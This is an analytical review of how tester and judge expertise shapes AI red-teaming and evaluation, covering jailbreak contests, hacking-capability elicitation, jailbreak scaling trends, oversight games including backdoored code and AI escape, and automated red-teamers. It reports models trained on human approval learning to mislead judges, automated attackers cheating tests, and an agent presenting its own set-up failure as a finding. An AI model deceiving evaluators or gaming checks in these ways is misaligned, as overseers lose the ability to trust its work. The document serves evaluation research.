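*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports widely varying results from a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Of the 217 entrants who solved at least one challenge, 213 solved the easiest and 74 the hardest. Of the 123 who solved the other ten challenges, 72 also solved the hardest, compared with only 2 of the remaining 94. This suggests that ability on moderately difficult tasks predicts ability on hard ones, and that an easy task is nearly useless for telling testers apart.

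But the contest can't show where that ability came from. The "experience tiers" in the analysis are based on the number of challenges solved, not on years or training. Time is again a confounder, since about half of the lower tier never opened the final challenge. Another 287 people registered but solved nothing. Some may have tried hard and failed, while others may never have started, and any estimate of how well beginners do depends heavily on how many were in each group.

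The way developers choose red-teamers makes experts and novices even harder to compare. For the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic asked applicants to describe themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, then invited 405 people to attack its safeguards. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and some never took part. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but the newcomers who get through such a process are unlikely to be typical, so a small gap between them and the full-time bug hunters would not show that experience is unimportant.

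A 2024 contest at DEF CON, a hacking convention, asked people to find flaws that a language model's documentation didn't mention. The winner of the prize for best single submission described the experience for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The winner began with an ordinary jailbreak, which earned a small bounty, and then learned from an organiser that the contest was about the claims in the documentation. The winning entry showed that the model would readily give false legal advice, which made it unsuitable for a whole class of uses. The winner gave most credit to understanding the task, followed by general knowledge of what models can do and a sense of which failures could hurt people. These strengths cover all three kinds of expertise, with skill at testing first, but this is one person's recollection, and many losing entrants may have had the same strengths.

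### Paying red-teamers to explore

If testers keep finding the same things, an organiser could pay them to look elsewhere. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, tried this in two randomised experiments with members of an online survey panel. The participants had to get a small language model to write harassing messages, and software scored each reply as they worked. The control group earned a bonus for harassment alone. The treatment group's bonus also depended on how different the reply was from earlier ones:

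bonus = maximum bonus × harassment score × novelty score

In the first experiment, the novelty score ran from 0 to 1, so for equally harassing replies the treatment group could earn no more than the control group. In the second, it ran from 1 to 2, so the treatment group would earn at least as much. If people were responding only to higher or lower pay, the two experiments should have given opposite results.

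Paying people for novelty reduced the main outcome, harassment multiplied by novelty, in both experiments. People paid for novelty tried more varied messages but were worse at getting harassing replies, and the gain in novelty was too small to compensate. They didn't send noticeably fewer messages, so they probably weren't just making less effort. Among replies that passed a minimum level of harassment, the ones they got were more novel, but that comparison leaves out the failures that the incentive may have caused.

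The evidence is fairly weak. Rehse and colleagues expected the opposite result, and their p-values of 0.025 and 0.037 come from one-sided tests of the reversed hypothesis. Two-sided tests would give roughly 0.05 and 0.07. The paper is also an unfinished draft with conflicting participant numbers. Its advice to recruit skilled red-teamers is plausible, but the experiments varied pay, not skill. A professional who can already break a model easily might respond to a bonus for novelty very differently from a panel member with half an hour to spare.

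### Outside and in-house teams in hacking tests

Measured hacking ability can depend heavily on who runs the test. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which a second team got much better results on a published test. On one set of hacking challenges, the original evaluation reported that GPT-4o solved up to 40%. Another team, which included Petrov and Volkov, reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of elicitation. In another case, Google's Project Zero raised success on one type of software flaw from 5% to 100% by changing the model's tools and instructions.

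These gains can't all be due to expertise. The later teams could learn from the earlier ones and had time to work on a test whose contents they knew, which can inflate a score. Even so, the original 40% figure gave a badly mistaken idea of what GPT-4o could do.

Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. To test whether outsiders would get better performance from AI models than an in-house team, they invited people to enter AI agents in two hacking contests in March 2025. The first had 20 challenges and a prize fund of $7,500. Four of the seven agents, including the best outside entry and one of Palisade's own two, solved 19 challenges. Palisade's other agent solved 14. The organisers had set the difficulty by testing this weaker agent on older challenges, aiming for a level at which it would solve about half. If they had relied on it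 alone, they would have underestimated what AI could do, but the result from their better agent, a standard coding tool with a suitable prompt, was enough to correct the mistake without outside help.

Outsiders did much better in the second contest, which had 62 challenges. The best outside agent solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. However, Palisade had not designed its agents to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The result shows how much testers can underestimate an AI's abilities by using one unsuitable tool, but it isn't a fair comparison of outside and in-house skill.

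Entrants also differed widely in how much time they spent and how they came to take part. The team behind the best outside agent had spent about 500 hours developing it. One individual spent 17 hours and still solved 19 challenges in the first contest, where the tasks were too easy to separate the leaders. Palisade invited 14 startups, research groups and AI developers to that contest, but only two accepted. The other three outside teams came forward on their own. Petrov and Volkov propose prizes as a cheap addition to in-house work. That seems reasonable, since an evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do needs only one entrant to succeed. But a poor result from a contest is hard to interpret, because the most capable people may have stayed away.

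### RAND's specialist group

An exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, found the most striking difference between testers on a biological threat. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked groups of three to play attackers and write a plan within seven weeks, using at most 80 hours per person. Twelve ordinary groups worked on four scenarios. In each scenario, one group had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility.

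Access to a model made no detectable difference for these groups. Those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). The researchers listed several possible reasons besides the models' limitations. One was that the participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, in which case the researchers could have found no effect even if the models were dangerous.

RAND also added three groups with different backgrounds, all working on the same scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third was skilled at jailbreaking but had no biological or operational background, and RAND added it after seeing the ordinary groups struggle to get useful answers. One of the operational groups, an ordinary group and the jailbreakers used the same model on this scenario. The operational group scored 1.25, the ordinary group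 3.24 and the jailbreakers 5.24, the highest score of all 15 groups. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a group seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

The researchers doubted that knowledge of models is the expertise to hire for. After reading the chat logs and consulting the group, they found that jailbreaking had not affected its performance. The group had done well on biology mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully, and hadn't needed the model for the central tactics of its plan. Walsh (2024), discussing the exercise in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the group as adept at interpreting the literature about language models, whereas the RAND report credits literature about gain-of-function research, which studies how changes to a pathogen give it new properties. The group's advantage may therefore have been general research ability,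 which isn't specific to any of the three kinds of expertise.

The score itself is also doubtful. The jailbreakers started and finished later than everyone else, and only four experts marked their plan instead of eight. Those experts also skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off the jailbreakers' 5.24 would give 4.74, which is below the 5.11 that one ordinary group scored in an easier scenario but still well above every other group in the jailbreakers' own scenario.

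The exercise measured the quality of plans, not whether testers recognised a dangerous capability, and models have changed too much since 2023 for its result on AI assistance to carry over. It still illustrates a risk in studies that use people to judge what a model makes possible. If RAND had recruited only groups like the one that scored 1.25, it could have mistaken the groups' limitations for the model's. But with only one or two groups of each specialist type, the effect of expertise can't be separated from differences between the particular people. Separating them would take several groups of each type, all with the same model, hours and judges.

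## Experiments on red-teaming a model more capable than the tester

Few organisations could recruit dozens of human testers at known skill levels and give them all the same instructions, hours and targets. Using AI models as the testers is cheap. A researcher can run twenty of them, from very weak to fairly strong, prevent them from learning between trials, and score testers and targets on the same exam. Having a weak model attack a strong one also gives an early indication of what people may face as models overtake them. However, the results describe models, so applying them to people requires further argument.

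### The capability-gap curve

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) reports the main experiment of this kind. In it, 22 attacker models tried to jailbreak 29 targets, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs. All the attacks ran on a single machine with eight processors, and access to the closed models cost about $2,000.

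The study measured the ability of attackers and targets with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 14 subject categories, including law, psychology and physics. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The success rate for each attacker-target pair is the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked, using the attack method that did best for that pair. On average, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had a higher exam score and less often when the target did.

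For a given target, Panfilov and colleagues could predict success from the difference between the two scores. They measured that difference on a logit scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is positive when the attacker is the more capable of the two. The logit stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for more than four times as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. Across the targets, the median line was

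logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

To forecast how often human red-teamers will succeed, the researchers assumed that a human would score 0.898, which has a logit of about 2.18. The line gives the logit of the success rate as 1.73 × gap − 0.79, where the gap is the red-teamer's logit minus the target's. Against a target with the same score, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. A target at 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, so the gap is −0.77 and the predicted rate is 11%. Against a target at 0.98, the gap is −1.72 and the predicted rate is 2%.

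The downward trend is better supported than these percentages. A curve based only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for closed models from OpenAI and Google, all of them more capable than any attacker. But the paper also gives a separate line for each target, and these are much less pessimistic. Leaving out four models that the forecast also excludes, 22 of the 23 lines have a higher intercept than −0.79. The median slope is 1.45 and the median intercept is 1.23. For an attacker at 0.898, the choice of line makes a large difference:

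| Target's score | Published median line | Medians of the separate lines | Line for OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 31% | 77% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 53% | 49% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 22% | 27% |

Panfilov and colleagues describe an attacker as highly effective while it exceeds or matches its target, which fits 77% better than 31%. The line for o3 fits the data poorly, accounting for less than half the variation (R² = 0.47). An organisation that planned around the published line would expect human red-teamers to almost never succeed against a target at 0.98, whereas the other two lines suggest that they would still succeed on about a quarter of the requests.

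The percentages also depend on the requests and on who marks the replies. All the attackers did substantially better on a second set of harmful requests, although the trend was similar. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight ways of marking identical outputs and finds that the choice of marker and cutoff can change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looks more robust.

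Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in the social-science parts of the exam, which the paper defines to include psychology, philosophy and health, and less strongly with their scores in science, engineering and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that attackers benefit from psychological insight and persuasiveness. This is a guess based on correlations, which were high for every subject because capable models do well at nearly everything. If the same is true of people, a red team made up only of chemists and programmers may be weak at getting past a model's refusals, though a team would still need chemists to tell whether an answer was dangerous.

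The four excluded models were three from Meta's Llama 2 series and an early Llama 3 model. They were far harder to break than their exam scores would suggest. Going by each model's own line, an attacker of equal ability would succeed on only 2% to 14% of requests. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Meta seems to have trained the Llama 3 model to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the general pattern again. A developer can therefore make even a weak model hard to break, though this sometimes makes the model less useful.

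### General ability and attacking skill

Later tests only partly support the idea that a more capable attacker is a better one. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), attacker models tried to talk other models past their guardrails on topics such as climate denial. An older, small attacker succeeded 10% of the time. Attackers from the newer Qwen3.5 family succeeded 27% to 28% of the time, and making them a hundred times larger had almost no effect. Anthropic's Opus, a stronger model from another family, did much better. But on two of the topics, even a stronger attacker gained nothing within a five-turn conversation.

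Training for the task can matter more than general ability. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), training raised a small attacker's success against GPT-4.1 by 40 to 62 percentage points, depending on the test and the type of conversation. In longer conversations, the trained model reached 90% on one set of requests, while an untrained model twice its size reached about 59%. An exam like MMLU-Pro wouldn't reveal this improvement. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their approach might miss such a jump, but they also noted that attackers trained on one target often did poorly against newer ones.

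The test that most directly contradicts the curve used human attackers. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition worked on them. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into safeguards. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

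The two results may be compatible. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same protective instructions and included some very weak models. AISI's comparison probably covered a narrower range of ability, which makes any correlation harder to see. Developers had also protected the models in it to very different degrees. An evaluator deciding how long to spend testing a new model would therefore learn more from its safeguards than from its exam scores.

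### Games between an overseer and a stronger model

Evaluators must also notice what a model is hiding. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. They measured skill at each game with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

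P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer) / 400))

where each E is a player's rating at that particular game. Equal ratings give 50%, and a deficit of 400 points gives about 9%. For general ability, the researchers used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then estimated how much skill at each game improves as general ability rises.

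| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success when 400 points behind in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story about a company | 9.4% |

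These percentages are calculated from the fitted trends. They assume a chain of oversight in which each overseer checks a somewhat stronger model, which then oversees the next, with the number of steps chosen to give the best chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Debate looks much safer than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

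In three of the games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. According to the fitted trends, an overseer that improved as fast as the model it was watching would win more often over time. Backdoor Code, the game closest to an evaluator's work, showed the reverse. Stronger attackers won more often there because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because they were better at hiding working ones. Engels and colleagues add that the backdoors were often obvious to people.

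Other researchers have since found cases in which general ability mattered little. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that nine models acting as monitors fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible score. The shortfall had no detectable relation to the models' capability (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71), though a sample of nine can reveal only a large effect. When the researchers supplied a procedure for making the check, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% among the seven models tested with and without it. Most of the misses came from not knowing what to compare, which better instructions can fix.

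Effort may also compensate for lower ability. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), models supervised AI agents as they worked and could step in to prevent damage. A small downloadable model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, shared the lead with Gemini 3.8 Flash. DeepSeek wrote about 8,700 tokens at each check and Gemini about 5,900, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 1,000. However, all the failures came from the weaker agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseeing a model far more capable than the supervisor.

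Larger models can also be less deceptive under oversight. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a preprint in which researchers used a lie detector to oversee Llama 3 models. Undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, though the trend held only when the detector was fairly accurate.

### How far the results apply to people

Panfilov and colleagues' forecast represents a human red-teamer by a single exam score, and it is sensitive to that score. If the person scored 0.80 instead of 0.898, the published trend line would give a 3% success rate against a target scoring 0.95, not 11%. The forecast also extends the trend well beyond the tested attackers, the strongest of which scored only about 0.62.

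The same expert could also be ahead of a model on one exam and behind it on another. The imagined red-teamer, with a score of 0.898, is far ahead of every attacker in the experiment. But on AISI's open-ended questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and by 2025 the best models beat those scores by up to 60%. Neither exam measures skill at red-teaming.

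Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a human who discovers a trick can reuse it on other requests, which their attackers could not do. Some tricks also carry over to other models. AISI's experience suggests that this continued learning matters. By December 2025 its red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, even though the effort needed rose roughly 40-fold between two of the models. They used a publicly known weakness against the first of these but had to develop a new attack for the second. A success rate over a fixed number of attempts would have fallen steeply, even though the red-teamers could still succeed given more time.

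An evaluator may need only one success, which is enough to show that a safeguard can fail but not to find every way it can fail. At a success rate of 2%, a red-teamer who tried 50 requests would have about a two-thirds chance of at least one success, if the requests were independent.

A falling success rate can also mean that the target has become safer. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer that could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the red-teamer's attacks, which made some of GPT-Red's skills obsolete without reducing its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are messages meant to override a developer's instructions.

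The jailbreaking experiments also cover only part of an evaluator's job. The researchers chose the harmful requests in advance and a separate model graded the results, so the attackers didn't have to think of a threat or recognise a dangerous answer. Getting past refusals matters less when a developer gives evaluators a version of the model without safeguards. An evaluator with that access can still miss a capability, but it is hard to estimate from the curve how often this happens.

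### Automated and human red-teaming

One way for testers to keep up with their targets is to build the tester from the newest model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tester that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. OpenAI trained the tester with about as much computing power as it used for the equivalent stage of training its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI argues that human red-teaming exercises take too long to design and run, and can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on.

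OpenAI recreated scenarios from the Gray Swan competition on hidden instructions. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while humans succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had no further training and could not try its attacks on the target first. It did much better when it could try them, and training improved it further. General ability alone would therefore not have produced GPT-Red's lead over humans.

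The 13% figure appears to be an average over attacks that many people wrote, so it could hide some very good attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The group comparison favours people, because up to about 500 of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run at each.

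These results are a reason to use both the best individual and the search. If their failures had been independent, together they would have succeeded in 1 − 0.25 × 0.31 ≈ 92% of the scenarios. The true figure is probably lower, since both are likely to fail against the same well-defended targets. Automated attackers have improved since 2025, and GPT-Red's results suggest that automation now outperforms most individual red-teamers on scenarios that someone has already specified.

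People may still be better at finding problems that nobody has specified. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls manual red-teaming critical for discovering new kinds of attack, and Wallace and colleagues accept that humans may find some that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. But an early version of GPT-Red also found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI and worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. People had set the limits it worked within, including what the attacker could alter and what counted as success, and a faster attacker won't find threats that those limits leave out.

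Relying on one automated red-teamer is especially risky after a developer has trained the target to resist it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 0.05% is good evidence that it resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker with different ideas. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low, and that results depend on who is in the red team and what instructions they have. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

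People also have to check the results of automated red-teaming. Automated red-teamers can cheat by changing parts of a test that a real attacker couldn't reach, so OpenAI used software and other models to reject invalid attacks. When OpenAI replayed old human attacks on GPT-5.6, the automatic scoring recorded one success, which a person inspected and found to be a mistake. Nasr and colleagues also checked their attacks by hand, and brought in human judges when competitors appealed against a score. Such checks work only while people can understand the attack and its result, and a more capable model can mislead the people judging it.

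## Experiments on judging work beyond the judge's own ability

Getting a model to show a dangerous capability achieves little if the evaluator misjudges what it wrote. A chemist might miss the capability by dismissing a workable synthesis because it looks odd, or raise a false alarm by accepting a fluent but useless recipe. Researchers have measured how often people make such errors, though mostly with exam questions, short programs and reading exercises rather than dangerous tasks.

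### What outsiders and specialists know

For GPQA, a 2023 benchmark, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions meant to be impossible to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. People who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes found later.

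Each question has four options, so someone who guesses every time will score about 25%. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

On this simple model, capable outsiders could answer only 12% of the questions without guessing, even with half an hour online, while specialists could answer 53% (65% after the adjustment). Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. This subset exaggerates the difference between specialists and outsiders, because its compilers kept only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

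Specialists can also struggle with questions within their own subject. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, and the virologists who took it answered questions in their own areas. Experts got 21.1% right on the 107 questions that don't require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A virologist evaluating a model will therefore often read laboratory advice that she could not have given herself.

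The early model scores on GPQA are out of date. GPT-4 got 39% on the Diamond questions when the benchmark came out. By 2025 the best models had overtaken people with PhDs on AISI's science questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra now scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

These exams measure whether people can answer a question, and checking someone else's answer is often easier. A person may be able to follow a proof they could never have found. But a model's explanation can also persuade people of something false. For both reasons, the exams can't show how well a specialist would judge a model's work.

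### Judges of models trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of judging, though it used fairly weak models and gave its human judges little time. It measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that rewards answers people rate highly. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers usually train a second model to predict them and use its predictions as the reward.

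The judges for the reading task were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had received the training.

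For the reading task, the researchers tried two stand-ins for human judges, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, people in a pilot tended to try two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
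|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly any more correct. In one version of the reading task, the judges did worse than chance.

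Training had made the models better at appearing correct. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently than the untrained model, which sometimes contradicted itself. Their programs were harder to read, so judges relied on running tests, and the faulty programs often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the judges approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, but immediately found the fault in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%.

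Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the version, made more errors after the model was trained to win approval, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. The judges didn't put in less effort either. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it misled people far less, which suggests that rewarding approval caused the increase in errors.

Adding more judges of the same kind would have helped less than if their errors had been independent, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On the programming task, one judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with another's, but only 0.49 with the truth. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between judges would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). An evaluation team therefore shouldn't treat agreement between two reviewers as strong evidence that they are right.

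The models had only about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and people without a time limit had written the answer key. The experiment therefore shows that a model can mislead people without being more capable than they are, if its training has rewarded it for their approval. It doesn't show what happens when a model is far more capable than its judge. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the judges' ability, so it's unclear whether specialists would have been harder to mislead. More time would probably have helped, but evaluators don't always have it. One person reading 5,000 transcripts in 72 hours, without sleeping, would have less than a minute for each.

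In a test for dangerous capabilities, approving wrong answers makes the model look more capable than it is. An evaluator that makes the same mistake when checking the model's work for hidden faults, such as a security hole the model deliberately put into a program, misses the fault.

### When the answer key is wrong

Evaluators can also underestimate a model by marking correct answers as wrong, as happened in a test of theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems with definite answers from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day, but someone from a neighbouring specialism would need much longer.

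GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems, at an average cost of about $2.33 each. It initially appeared to have got several of these wrong, but when the organisers consulted the specialists who had written them, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, the model's answer proved right in every case. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The problem's wording was somewhat imprecise, and no other model solved it either.

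If, for example, the key had been wrong on four problems and nobody had checked, the organisers would have recorded five failures instead of one. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent failures will be mistakes in the key, so an evaluator who trusts the key may conclude that progress has stalled when the key is just not accurate enough to measure it. Other hard benchmarks have similar problems. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, although the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

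The physicists could correct the key because the organisers had turned every answer into numbers that were hard to guess. Two people who independently get the same long number are probably both right. If their numbers differ, at least one has made a mistake, and a specialist knows which calculation to recheck. A model far better at calculation than its judges can therefore still help them find their own errors.

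The method is less reliable when the two answers aren't independent. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a tool's error could have ended up in the answer key and a model could then have repeated it. The organisers would have had little reason to recheck an answer that matched the key.

### Grading open-ended work

A research plan or a graphic has no numerical answer, so someone has to decide whether it is good enough. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning experiments. Each model had one attempt, no human help and about as much background as a new employee would get. Epoch AI graded the results by hand against its own standards. *We tried to automate Epoch*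 (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

One of the mistakes they describe occurred in an AI evaluation. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The staff at Epoch recognised that the set-up was at fault, but a reader who didn't know about token limits might well have believed the finding.

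In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, some of them newer, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results fell short.

Epoch's graders were judging the kind of work they do themselves, so they weren't behind the models in the way that the virologists probably are. The study is good evidence that experienced people can still find faults in the best models' open-ended work, but little evidence of what will happen once models can do that work as well as they can. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch has already dropped one simple task, basic chart-making, from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try.

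People also disagree about what good work is. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, human judges agreed on which of two pieces of work was better only 70% of the time, according to the podcast Justified Posteriors. Suppose that one piece really is better, and that each judge independently recognises it with probability q. Then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.70

which gives q ≈ 0.82, so each judge would be wrong nearly one time in five. If judges share the same biases, as Wen and colleagues' judges did, they could be wrong more often than that and still agree 70% of the time.

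People may find it easier to judge work beyond their own ability when they can compare it with a good human example. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an AI's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model met this standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. But once a model is much better than professionals, judges can tell that its work is better than the example but not by how much.

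### Critiques written by a model

An evaluator judging a model's work can ask a second model to criticise that work, then decide which criticisms are correct. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. People then rated critiques of this code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT.

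CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because some didn't know the software libraries involved. The difference was smaller on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, where people preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time.

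The critic also flagged nonexistent bugs and trivial issues much more often than people did. When reviewers started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments, they covered serious problems about as thoroughly as the critic alone, and much more thoroughly than unaided reviewers. They also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic, though still more than people working without it.

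The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When a person rechecked an answer the critic had objected to, using its critique, they found a serious problem 24% of the time, compared with 6% when a second reviewer checked "flawless" answers without critiques. The critic had chosen which answers people rechecked, and it had probably chosen worse ones, so the fourfold difference doesn't mean that critiques made people four times as good at finding faults. Some people may also have accepted a criticism that they would have rejected with more thought. Selecting worse answers is useful in itself, because an evaluator with thousands of transcripts has to decide which to read.

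Critics that made more claims found more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. If missing a problem is much worse than raising a false alarm, an evaluator should ask for long critiques, provided there is time to check them. But the evaluator must be able to tell which criticisms are right. If a critic objects that a synthesis would fail because of an obscure side reaction, a chemist who couldn't judge the synthesis may not be able to judge the objection either.

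The evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. In TheoPhysEval, an automated check after the final runs identified two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use. Specialists could easily confirm this, and the organisers changed the marking to accept either convention. By contrast, the Anthropic monitor that treated a model's claim to be in a simulation as true would have misled anyone relying on it. A critic from a different developer might help, though it could still share blind spots with the model under test. Reviewers who always start from a critique may also get out of practice at finding faults themselves.

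### What people can still check

A judge much less capable than a model can still check its work if someone else, or a machine, can do the difficult part of the checking. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step mechanically, so nobody has to follow the whole argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. OpenAI's AI-written proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, shows how much reading this can spare people. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

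Exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, can also be easy to check. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI found GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, could build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An evaluator can see that such an exploit gets into the browser without understanding it. The test has to be sealed off from real systems, and the model must not be able to tamper with whatever records success.

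Running an exploit can prove that a model is able to write one, because the exploit only has to work once. An ordinary program has to work on every input, which is why running one misled Wen and colleagues' judges. Passing five tests is weak evidence that a program always works, especially after training has rewarded the model for passing simple tests. A failed exploit also proves very little, because the model may have needed more tokens or a better prompt.

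Measurements can also keep a model's account of its work from misleading an evaluator. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, and warn that AI "will claim otherwise". An evaluator who couldn't tell whether a method was clever could still measure how much it helped.

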